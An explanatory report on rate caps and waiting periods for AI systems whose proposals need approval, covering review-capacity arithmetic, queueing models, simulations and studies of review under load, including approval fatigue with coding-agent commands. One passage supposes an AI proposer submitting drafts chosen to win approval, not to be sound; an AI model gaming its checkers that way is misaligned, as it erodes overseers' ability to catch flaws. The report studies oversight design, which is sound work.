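# Rate limits and waiting periods for AI systems that propose decisions

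## What it means to limit an AI proposer

Limits on AI proposers restrict how many proposals an AI system may submit for approval in a given period, or how soon a proposal may take effect. They don't depend on whether a particular proposal is good. They apply to a common arrangement in which an AI system drafts something, such as a change to a program, a scientific paper, a rule or a plan, and somebody else has to approve it before anything happens, so that the system does not decide alone. Pace matters because AI systems can now draft proposals faster than people, or weaker AI systems, can check them.

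The most ordinary case is software development. On GitHub, a code-hosting platform, a programmer proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request, which someone with authority over the project can accept, send back or reject. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now open pull requests too. Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, reported that automations in Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, can learn from their own results and propose changes for developers to approve. The arrangement is the same when a patent examiner rules on an application, or a referee on a paper, that an AI system helped to draft.

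Some law relies on similar human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use, though the high-risk obligations have been delayed until December 2027 at the earliest. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object that the article assumes a person can follow a system's behaviour in real time and can still halt or reverse its actions, both of which agents make difficult. Requiring approval beforehand partly answers this objection, because the person reviews the proposal before anything irreversible has happened. But Gardhouse and colleagues also point to the speed and scale at which agents work, and an approval step helps little with that, because someone reviewing a thousand finished drafts is hardly better placed than someone watching a thousand live actions.

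### Proposers, checkers and the time that review takes

A *proposal* is an item that takes effect only if a *checker* approves it. The *proposer* is the system or person that submits the proposal, and the checker is the person, panel or other AI system that must approve or reject it. An agent that acts first and reports afterwards is not a proposer in this sense, so limits on proposals will not restrain it.

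*Review depth* is how thoroughly the checker examines one proposal, measured roughly by the time spent on it. The measure really is rough: an expert's ten minutes may be worth a novice's hour, and a tired reader can spend an hour on a file and take in very little. Its merit is that institutions can record it. *Review capacity* is the checking time available per period at the depth the decisions require, and *review load* is the number of proposals multiplied by the checking time each one needs. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a design for controlling AI-assisted submissions to institutions such as patent offices, courts and journals, puts these quantities into a single condition. Write V for the number of proposals in a period, L for the checking time each one needs and C for capacity. Proper review of everything is then possible only if

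V × L ≤ C.

Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The accounting is hard to dispute, but it is uncertain how much time a given kind of proposal needs and what checkers do when the condition fails.

Suppose a board has 100 hours a week to review proposals, and each proposal takes one hour. When people write the proposals, the work of drafting keeps the number below 100 in most weeks, so nobody thinks about limits. If the board's organisation then adopts an AI system that can submit 1,000 proposals a week, reviewing them all would take ten times as many hours as the board has.

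The board could read 100 proposals properly and leave 900 unread, give all 1,000 six minutes each, or approve most of them on trust. It could also drift into any of these without deciding to, which is perhaps more likely. Naito argues that an overloaded institution rations its attention whatever it does, either by stating a rule for who gets reviewed or, unannounced, through delay and thinner scrutiny. The members still sign the approvals, and the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in that position a "moral crumple zone", meaning that they absorb the responsibility for a system's failures without having kept meaningful control over it.

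A *structural check* is a restraint built into the procedure that binds the proposer regardless of a proposal's merit. If the board accepts 100 proposals a week, it turns away the 101st even if that one is the best. This will sometimes be a defect, but a fixed limit avoids a dilemma that Naito describes. Someone or something has to select which proposals reach the checkers. If an AI system selects them by judging their content, its errors re-enter the process. If people do, they use up the hours that the selection was meant to save. Counting proposals requires no judgment of their content. The count is also the same however persuasive a proposal is, which matters more as the proposer becomes more capable than the checker.

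### Why the pace of proposing has become a question

According to GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of the platform's pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. Agents drafted about 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times as many as in March. These figures imply that the total number of pull requests, including those written by people, grew about two and a half times in half a year. The time projects had for reviewing them is unlikely to have grown as much.

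Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that GitHub counts only the agents it can detect, so the reported share is a minimum, and that it counts who opened each pull request, not how much of the code they wrote. Many of the 110 million presumably come from a developer's own agent working on the developer's own project, where the same person gives the instruction and approves the result, so no one else has to review them. *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the counts measure activity, not the quality of the software.

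The evidence is about the volume of proposals, with some indication of how long each takes to check. Rojas reports that about 87% of agent-started pull requests change more than one file, compared with 79% of those without a detected agent. The number of files is a crude proxy for checking time, but it gives no sign that proposals are getting easier to check as their number grows. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that code review was a bottleneck across 718 firms that use such tools.

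There is an economic reason to expect the gap to widen. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model in which the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls more slowly, and may even rise, because it depends on scarce experts and on how long it takes to find out whether the work was sound. The model predicts that organisations will use unverified work anyway, and let hidden risks build up, because automation saves them so much. This prediction comes from theory rather than measurement, but it explains why an organisation might not slow its proposer voluntarily, even when its checkers are plainly overwhelmed.

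*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider worry, of which the overloaded board is a small instance. It argues that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without human labour and thought, and that people could gradually lose their influence as AI systems take over the work, without any revolt or seizure of power. In its picture of government, the part closest to the subject of this report, politicians still pass the laws, but AI systems advise them on what to pass, draft the text and explain existing law. Officials keep the formal power to review and approve decisions, but the decisions have become too complex for them to judge without relying on yet more AI. Competition drives the process, since firms and states that keep strict human oversight fall behind those that give it up. This is an argument from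 incentives about a possible future, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it along with a related scenario. The argument also combines two problems that need different remedies. A limit can help a checker who has too little time for each proposal, but not one who could not understand a proposal given any amount of time.

### Ways to slow the proposer

A *rate cap* limits how many proposals may enter review per interval, or how many may be open at once. A *cooling-off period* sets a minimum time before the checker decides on a proposal or before the proposal takes effect. *Allocation of throughput* distributes the right to propose, as a scarce resource, among proposers by quota, price, lottery or some other rule.

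The board might limit submissions to 100 proposals a week. It might make each proposal wait two weeks after submission before taking effect, which gives members and outsiders time to object but does not by itself reduce the weekly load of 1,000 hours. Or, if several departments each run an AI system, it might divide its 100 hours among them and let each department choose what to send. Institutions have begun to adopt such rules. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

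A limit can also take effect only when reviewers are overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy many agents, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each tier of risk. The organisation then watches for signs of trouble in the age of the queue, each reviewer's approvals per hour, the time they spend on each item and the number of deliberately planted errors they catch. Once the load passes the maximum, the system must introduce delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The first two responses slow the proposer, but the third raises review capacity, so an organisation that can find extra reviewers quickly enough may never need to slow anything.

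These devices limit the flow of proposals from an AI system to a checker, without making the system think more slowly. In software, "rate limit" usually refers to traffic in the other direction, meaning a ceiling on how many requests a customer may send to a service per minute. Suppose the board's organisation runs its AI system at a tenth of the speed, so that it submits 100 proposals a week instead of 1,000. Ten copies of the slowed system would bring the number back to 1,000. If the board instead admits only 100 proposals a week in total, the system may run as fast as the hardware allows, and in as many copies. It might write 1,000 drafts and submit the 100 that look best. The board would then read a selection, which could mean better proposals or merely proposals better suited to winning approval.

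Rate limits and waiting periods also do not cap how capable AI systems may become. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with OpenAI on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the plan would require safeguards before each step up. A capability limit concerns which systems exist, while a limit on submissions restricts how much of an existing system's output competes for a checker's time. An organisation could adopt either without the other, but neither can replace the other, because an AI system no cleverer than the members of the board can still overwhelm them with 1,000 proposals a week.

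### The argument for a limit

The case for slowing the proposer runs through five premises, and it needs all of them.

1. **Proposals outrun capacity.** The proposer can submit more than the checkers can examine at the depth the decisions require, and the excess lasts. For a brief surge, overtime would do.

2. **Overload degrades review.** Checkers with too much to read look less closely, and approve things they would have refused given enough time. They might instead hold the depth constant and let the queue grow. In that case the damage would take the form of delay, and the quality of each decision would survive.

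3. **Faster checking cannot fully close the gap.** More reviewers, better tools and AI checkers all raise capacity, but not by enough, or not in a way that lets the people responsible rely on the result. The premise fails wherever a mechanical or formal check can establish that a proposal is correct, and Naito leaves such fields out of the argument for that reason.

4. **A limit restores review.** When fewer proposals arrive, the checkers spend the time they gain on examining each one properly. For the board this means that members who receive 100 proposals really do give each of them an hour, and that an hour is enough to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

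5. **The limit is worth its cost and can be kept.** The board holds back as many as 900 proposals a week, some of them valuable, and whoever would have gained from them has a reason to work around the rule or press for its repeal. Kulveit and colleagues expect this of any measure that restricts the influence of AI: the more value it sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to circumvent it. They therefore regard such measures mostly as stopgaps, though possibly important ones on the way to something more robust.

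## The arithmetic of proposals and review capacity

### When proposals outnumber the hours

Naito's condition, V × L ≤ C, requires that the work proposals create not exceed the hours available to do it. In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) calculate this work for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS received 30,709 papers in 2026, 42% more than in 2025. About three reviewers read each paper, and the paper allows two hours for a proper review. Each submission therefore needs about six hours, and the whole conference about 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work for one person.

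Capacity is harder to estimate. *Peer Review at Capacity*, an editor's view from 2026, cites a study of biomedical research in which total reviewing capacity could exceed demand under several assumptions, yet 20% of the researchers did between 69% and 94% of the reviews. An institution that counts everyone qualified to check can greatly overestimate C.

If the board that receives 1,000 proposals a week keeps spending an hour on each review, its backlog grows by 900 a week. After a year, 46,800 proposals are waiting, and the board would need nine years to clear them even if the AI system stopped making proposals that day. Six-minute reviews would prevent the backlog. With half-hour reviews, the board would get through 200 proposals a week and the backlog would grow by 800.

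Machines can sometimes do part of the checking, for example by running a program's tests. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) describes a case where a fifth of the checking is mechanical and people have time for half of the rest. The share of checking that gets done is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the volume of proposals doubles and people's hours stay the same, the share falls to 40%. It can't fall below the mechanical 20%, and if all of the checking is mechanical, it stays at 100% at any volume.

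### Queues near full load

According to queueing theory, delays become serious even before the load reaches capacity.

In the simplest standard model, proposals arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate λ (lambda). A single checker takes them in order of arrival. Review times vary at random too, and a checker who was never idle would finish μ (mu) proposals per week on average. University of Bristol's *Simple queueing models* (2012), a set of lecture notes, derives the average time that a proposal spends in the system, including its own review:

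W = 1 / (μ − λ).

Suppose the board works as one checker with μ = 100. If 90 proposals arrive each week, the average proposal gets its decision after a tenth of a week, or ten of the board's 100 working hours. It spends nine hours waiting and one under review. If 99 arrive, the average time is a whole week, ten times as long, although the board still has enough hours to review everything. At 100, the formula gives no finite answer.

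Proposals wait because arrivals and review times vary. In an example from TU Delft lecture notes, proposals arrive at regular intervals and every review takes the same time, so no proposal waits as long as the load stays below capacity. When arrivals and review times are random, quiet spells and rushes alternate, and a checker can't save idle hours for the next rush. At exactly full load, those lost hours are never made up, so the queue keeps growing, though only in proportion to the square root of time. Individual times also vary widely around the average. By a formula in TU Eindhoven's *The M/M/1 system*, about one proposal in seven takes more than twice the average time, and one in twenty more than three times.

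A board that can review 100 proposals a week should therefore admit fewer than 100. Even if the AI system spaces its submissions evenly, some reviews will overrun, and without slack the backlog will gradually grow. A cap of 90 provides that slack but leaves the members with nothing to review for about ten hours a week, which will look like waste to anyone whose proposal the cap has kept out.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for other patterns of review time. The average wait before a review begins is the product of three factors:

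wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time.

Here ρ (rho) is the load as a fraction of capacity, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The basic model has c = 1, which gives the nine-hour wait above at 90% load. If every review took exactly an hour, c would be zero and the wait would halve to four and a half hours. Making proposals more uniform in size can therefore shorten the wait, even when their average size stays the same.

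The formula still assumes that proposals arrive independently, which is doubtful for an AI system that can finish a week's drafts overnight. If the system submits all 90 on Monday morning, the average wait for a decision is about 45 working hours even without any randomness, so the spacing of submissions can matter as much as their number.

Little's law holds without any of these assumptions. It states that the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. John Little proved it in 1961, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof for any finite period. If the number of open proposals is plotted over a year, the area under the curve is the total time that proposals spent open, because each proposal adds to the count for as long as it waits. Dividing that area by the length of the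 year gives the average number open, and dividing it by the number of proposals gives the average time each was open. The first average therefore equals the second multiplied by the arrival rate.

The law holds whatever order the checkers work in, and an institution can apply it to records it probably keeps already. If the board takes in and decides 90 proposals a week and has 450 open on average, a proposal spends an average of five weeks in the system. If a limit allowed at most 200 open proposals at once and the board decided 100 a week, the average time could not exceed two weeks. Some of that speed would come from leaving out the time drafts spend with the proposer, waiting for a place to come free.

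### Missed flaws: volume and depth

Overload causes delays if checkers keep reviewing each proposal as thoroughly, and makes reviews less accurate if they don't. In an invented example, 2% of proposals are flawed, and the board's members catch 80% of flaws when they spend an hour on a proposal but only 20% when they spend six minutes. Cutting the review from an hour to six minutes would raise the share of proposals with an undetected flaw from 0.4% to 1.6%.

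| Proposals a week | Time for each | Hours needed | Flawed | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 hour | 100 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 6 minutes | 100 | 20 | 4 | 16 |

When the AI system arrives and the board keeps its 100 hours, missed flaws rise from 0.4 to 16 a week, a factor of 40. Higher volume accounts for a factor of ten and shallower review for a factor of four. Ten boards that spent an hour on each proposal would still miss ten times as many flaws as one board, but they would also approve ten times as many sound proposals. Shallower review brings no such benefit by itself, and it raises the share of approved proposals that are flawed from about 0.4% to 1.6%.

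Whether a limit of 100 proposals a week is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed flaw does. If the board never rejects a sound proposal, the limit leads it to approve 882 fewer sound proposals a week and miss 15.6 fewer flaws, so it gives up about 57 sound proposals for each missed flaw it avoids. That isn't worthwhile if the typical flaw is a misaligned button, but it probably is if the typical flaw is a security hole in a payment system.

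In the table, the hurried board catches 4 flaws a week and the careful board catches 1.6, though both have the same 100 hours. The usual argument for limits tends to leave this out. The limit reduces missed flaws mainly because it keeps 18 of the 20 flawed proposals from reaching the board, along with the 882 sound ones. Careful review would catch more flaws in total only if a six-minute review caught fewer than 8% of them.

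Much therefore depends on how quickly a checker finds errors. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with review time, towards a floor of errors that no amount of review would find, so the early minutes are the most productive. The invented figures fit such a curve if the member misses about 14% of flaws however long they look. But the curve may not fit some flaws. A member who has to understand a whole plan before seeing its weakness will find nothing in six minutes, and the 20% is much too optimistic for flaws of that kind.

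In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, checkers also have to repair some of the flaws they miss, so their load is the review time plus the expected repair time. If each missed flaw took six hours to repair, the hurried board would spend 96 hours a week repairing its 16, nearly its entire capacity. The careful board would spend less than two and a half hours. An institution that has to repair its own mistakes therefore saves less time by hurrying than its review times suggest, while one whose mistakes affect outsiders instead may not notice the difference.

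### Load that compounds

The board's load was fixed at 1,000 proposals a week, but volume has been growing. If load grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows by a constant amount, load eventually overtakes capacity, however large the initial margin (Naito, Proposition 1).

The simplest version holds capacity fixed. If the load starts at a fraction u of capacity and grows at a rate g, it reaches capacity after

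ln(1/u) / ln(1 + g) years.

If the review load grows 30% a year and starts at half of capacity, it reaches capacity in ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6, years. Doubling capacity delays the overload by another 2.6 years. The next doubling takes twice as many new reviewers and adds the same delay. Hiring enough reviewers each year to add 15% of the original capacity postpones the overload from the third year to the fifth.

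Naito draws three conclusions. First, extra capacity or a one-off cut in load delays overload only logarithmically, so each doubling of capacity adds the same amount of time. Second, lowering the growth rate is far more effective. A load that starts at half of a fixed capacity reaches that capacity in five years if it grows 15% a year, and in 14 years if it grows 5%. Third, capacity can keep pace indefinitely only if it grows at the same compound rate as the load, so the workforce of trained human reviewers must grow as fast as AI-assisted output.

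Growth of 30% is plausible. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026), which Naito cites, reports that mathematics submissions to arXiv from January to August 2026 were 33.5% higher than in the same months of 2025. Submissions to NeurIPS grew faster, and pull requests on GitHub much faster. But a compound rate has to persist, and a year or two of rapid growth could also be a single jump as people adopt a new tool, in which case Proposition 1 would describe only the jump.

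The assumption that review capacity grows only linearly is also doubtful. In peer review, submitters also review, so more submitters can mean more reviewers. *Science Utopia* (2026), a simulation of academic research with language models, finds that when the number of researchers grows, submissions rise substantially but each active reviewer still writes about two reviews. When authors instead resubmit rejected papers, the number of reviews per active reviewer rises to 6.64.

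Growth driven by AI is probably more like resubmission, because much of it comes from people who each submit more. Nee and colleagues found that the share of active mathematics authors with at least five submissions rose from 2.45% to 3.80%, and the share with at least ten rose from 0.21% to 0.49%. An AI system that only proposes adds to the review load without adding any reviewers.

A cap on submissions slows the growth of the review load if it turns proposals away, but it doesn't reduce the time each proposal takes to check. For example, the load might grow by 30% a year because there are 14% more proposals and each takes 14% longer to check. If a cap holds the number of proposals constant, the load still grows by 14% a year, and an institution using half of a fixed review capacity reaches full capacity in 5.3 years instead of 2.6. If the checking time per proposal is also constant, the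 load doesn't grow and never exceeds capacity.

The cap may itself increase the checking time. Naito expects applicants who can't submit more items to put more into each one, since AI makes it easy to add claims, pages and references. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a checker who has time for only part of an item. As the item grows and the checking time does not, a successful partial check becomes weaker evidence that the whole is reliable, especially when errors are sparse. Suppose a proposal contains one false claim and the checker examines ten claims at random. The chance of finding it is 50% if the proposal contains 20 claims and 5% if it contains 200, although a cap that only counts proposals would count either as one.

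### Naito's simulation of delayed overload

Naito also simulates how long different strategies would keep the load within capacity. An institution can devote all its resources to supervision, by adding reviewers and improving their tools. It can also limit submissions by each verified person, or combine that limit with a cost score, which estimates the checking time of a submission from countable features such as its length and makes high-scoring submissions harder to file. Naito runs the model with 100,000 random draws of its parameters and records the first year in which the load exceeds capacity.

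| Strategy | First overload (median year) | Demand beyond capacity in year 10 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision only | 5 | 82% |
| Supervision and a limit | 5 | 63% |
| Supervision, a limit and a cost score | 8 | 50% |

The limit and score together outlast supervision alone in 91.2% of the draws. That percentage depends on the range Naito chose for each parameter and is not an estimate of what would happen in a real institution. Naito assumed that volume grows by 10% to 27% a year and checking time per submission by 10% to 40%, but there is no direct evidence for the second range. Nobody has tried the cost score, so its strength and durability are guesses too.

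The result is sensitive to those guesses. In Naito's pessimistic case, the score removes half of the load at first, but its effect fades to nothing over five years as submitters learn to evade it. The ordering then reverses, with supervision alone outlasting the combined strategy in 31.4% of draws, the combined strategy lasting longer in 19.9%, and ties in the rest. This case may not be especially pessimistic, since Naito thinks submitters with AI tools could learn to evade the score within one or two years.

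A limit without a score appears to do poorly. When Naito switches the score off in the combined strategy, the remaining strategy outlasts supervision alone in only 16.1% of draws and falls short of it in 54.9%. An assumption about money and staff explains much of this. Under supervision alone, capacity grows each year by 10% to 20% of its initial level. Under the combined strategy it grows by only 2% to 8%, on the assumption that running the controls takes resources away from review. The run without a score keeps this slower growth, so it still deducts resources for a score the institution doesn't have.

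If the limit takes no capacity away from review, it never does worse than supervision alone. It does better in about half of the draws with moderate growth in volume, and in about 80% of those where volume grows by 50% to 100% a year. Assuming that the limit takes no review capacity seems reasonable for a website that already knows its users and only has to count their submissions, but less reasonable for an institution that would have to start verifying identities.

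The limit in the model is also loose. It restricts volume only after it has doubled, which takes about three to seven years at the assumed growth rates. Many of the simulated institutions are already overloaded by then, which helps explain why the limit leaves the median first overload at year 5 but makes a clear difference by year 10. When Naito tightens the limit so that volume can rise by only a quarter, the combined strategy delays the median first overload by four years instead of three.

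The model makes other assumptions that favor the limit. Naito's limit applies to each verified person, but the equations cap total submissions, as if the number of submitters could not grow. The model also starts with a load between 10% and 50% of capacity. If checking time per submission stays constant, the limit prevents overload for all 30 simulated years, but this follows directly from the chosen numbers, because the load starts at no more than half of capacity and at most doubles. The board, whose load starts at ten times its capacity, would need a cap far below its present volume.

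The model leaves out two effects with opposite implications for rate limits. A limit creates an incentive to pack more into each submission, which would weaken the limit. Reviewers also become less accurate when overloaded, which would count against relying on supervision alone.

The strategy determines what happens to the 82% of demand beyond capacity in year 10. With supervision alone, it gets a nominal review or none. Naito's full design also caps reviewers' hours, so they can keep examining what they admit at the required depth, and the excess has to wait or stay out. The cap does not by itself keep the queue short. If demand keeps growing at a compound rate, the backlog stays bounded only if the institution admits an ever smaller share of what people want to submit. By year 20, more than 90% of demand exceeds capacity in the median draw under every strategy.

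## Whether review gets worse under load

The argument for a limit holds only if overload worsens reviewers' judgment and doesn't just lengthen the queue. In the missed-flaws example, this effect was an assumption and the figures were invented.

### How load could weaken judgment

Load can worsen review most directly by reducing the time available for each proposal. A checker with twice as many proposals and the same hours has half as long for each and must leave something out. The checker will most likely skip work that nobody would notice was missing, such as opening a second file to see whether a change breaks it.

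Fatigue can set in even at an ordinary pace. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported on a review of experiments in which radiologists read scans in long sessions. In the four experiments that recorded time, the time per case fell by 9% to 23%. The three with the longest sessions also showed signs of lower sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities found) or higher specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared). Both changes would follow if tired readers became more willing to call a scan normal. But the researchers cautioned that the test sets contained unusually many abnormal cases, and readers may have been adjusting to them.

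Habituation is hard to separate from tiredness, though rest might relieve only the tiredness. Each approval that leads to no visible harm gives a checker another reason to expect the next one to be harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people keep clicking "approve" and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Reviewers also check less when faults are rare, and then miss a disproportionate share of them, according to research cited by Naito. If a rate limit lets a proposer submit only 100 of its 1,000 drafts, the proposer will presumably choose the ones with the fewest visible faults. Reviewers will then see faults less often and may pay less attention, even though they have more time for each proposal.

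A limit on submissions gives checkers more time, and it relieves fatigue if the organisation lets them stop when the queue is empty. It may do little to change their habit of approving.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of review under a growing load. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per person within a year. The researchers obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

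The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The study by He and colleagues separates reviews in which a person wrote at least one comment from silent approvals, in which the reviewer wrote nothing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
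| A human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent human approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. It seems the company had already reached its capacity for commented review, so the extra pull requests went through without comments.

The percentages understate the change in absolute numbers. Suppose the company had 1,000 pull requests a month before the surge and 3,100 after it. By the shares in the table, the number that people commented on would have risen from about 390 to about 650, and the number that no person reviewed would have risen from about 110 to about 990.

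Delays also grew at first. Before the surge, 90% of pull requests that drew a human comment were merged within about 63 hours of the first recorded change. This 90th percentile peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell because the company let more of them skip commented review.

None of this produced a visible drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that revert an earlier change declined slightly across the company, and it didn't rise among developers after they adopted AI. He and colleagues also checked whether developers who opened an AI-authored pull request soon opened a bug fix in the same repository. These developers opened more fixes within a week than those who opened other pull requests, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same amount. The two increases differed by 0.3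 percentage points, which could easily arise by chance (p = 0.78).

The reviewers may have practised sensible triage. Half of all pull requests already got a silent approval before the surge, presumably because many changes need no discussion. With AI reviewers catching routine mistakes, people could save their comments for the changes that needed them. AI-authored pull requests also drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. If reviewers had been approving AI's work without scrutiny, they would have written fewer.

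But triage works best when the additional changes are easy, and these don't appear to have been. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. As developers used AI more, their bug fixes and new features increased faster than their pull requests overall. Reviewers were approving more changes without comment, and those changes were bigger.

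The other reading is that the company's changes received less scrutiny and that reverts are too coarse a measure to show it. Before anyone reverts a change, somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it instead of patching it. People may miss more faults when fewer of them read the code. A security hole can go undiscovered for years, and nobody reverts a change merely because it makes the program harder to maintain. He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but accept that they can't rule out defects, incidents or maintenance costs that their measures miss. Code review also spreads knowledge of a program among colleagues, and a silent approval does less of that even when the code is sound.

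The study can't settle whether review gets worse under load, because AI review expanded just as human review thinned. A steady revert rate might mean that the lost human comments had never prevented many reverts, or that AI reviewers replaced them well. The study also covers only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI and had no cap on spending for AI tools. It does show that when the load per reviewer doubled, the number of reviews with comments per reviewer barely rose, which is discouraging for anyone who expects reviewers to absorb a surge by working harder.

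Silent approvals are a useful measure because most review systems record them automatically, but their level shows little about how carefully people review. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who never opened the file, and under the study's definition "looks good" counts as a comment. A rising share within one team is more informative if the team's commenting customs haven't changed. It would stop being informative if managers set a target for comments, because reviewers would then write them even when they had nothing to say.

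In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), however, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that people had become more careful with agents' work in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests that people wrote. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with research by Yu and others, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

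They also warn that such results can reverse depending on how reviewers are counted. In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for pull requests by people. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

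### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents also ask for approval on a much smaller scale. Anthropic built Claude Code to ask its user before it runs a command or modifies a file, so a long task can bring dozens of requests. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default on most of its plans. In this mode, a classifier screens the commands instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives as one reason that users approve 97% of the requests, and suggests that manual review can become habitual.

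The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show inattention. Anthropic assumes that most of the commands are safe, and if 97% of them are, a perfectly alert user would approve 97%. To measure attention, someone has to present commands known to be dangerous and count how many the user stops.

Anthropic ran such a test, according to the results relayed by Hyrax, a software company's blog. The testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed flat as sessions went on.

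The fall in the share of commands blocked, from 17% to 5%, is good evidence that attention fades with repetition. Every command counted was dangerous, so a reviewer whose attention held steady would have blocked about the same share throughout. But load doesn't explain why people who had barely begun still let five out of six dangerous commands through. Perhaps they couldn't tell that the commands were dangerous, or took less care in a test than they would with their own files. Anthropic also gains commercially when its agent can work without interruption, so it had a reason to publish a test in which manual approval did badly.

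Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. This fits the idea behind rate limits, that people give real attention to a few substantial decisions and very little to a stream of small ones. The comparison is loose, though, because a user may reject a sound plan that isn't what they had in mind, so the 39% doesn't measure how many mistakes users caught.

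### Review time cut for unrelated reasons

Radiologists have compared quick reviews with slow ones to find out whether haste causes errors, but the results are confusing. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison of scans whose reports did and didn't contain errors. For CT scans, the reports with errors took 25.8 minutes on average and the others took 25.0. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 minutes and 1.0. Neither difference was statistically significant, in samples of 27 CT scans and 30 X-rays. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* reports a study in which errors were associated with busier shifts but also with longer reading times.

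Such comparisons can hide the harm done by rushing. Difficult scans take longer to read and are easier to get wrong, so slow readings will contain many errors even if every reader would have done worse in less time. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* describes a long-running dispute in which many of the studies cover a few radiologists and a limited number of scans. Better evidence comes from cases where something other than the item determines how long the checker spends on it.

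Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies*, had five radiologists report CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (about 27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed.

The reported p-value of 0.032 makes the result look firmer than it is. The test treats the 60 cases at each speed as independent, but the same five people read them all, and one or two unusual readers could shift the total considerably. Sokolovskaya said in an interview that confirming the finding would require a larger study across several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to the normal workload. The experiment shows that halving the time can do serious damage, but it gives only a very rough estimate of how much.

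Patent examination provides far more data. The US Patent Office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application, and each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts that time by roughly 10% to 15%. Applications reach examiners within a technical group more or less at random, so a promoted examiner gets less time for the same sort of work. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed almost 9,000 examiners through their promotions, using about 1.16 million applications that the office decided between 2002 and 2012.

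The table shows the hours for one technical field, artificial intelligence, and the rise in the grant rate across all fields. Both grant-rate columns compare examiners' grant rates with their own rates at GS-7, the lowest grade shown.

| Pay grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate (points) | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
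| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

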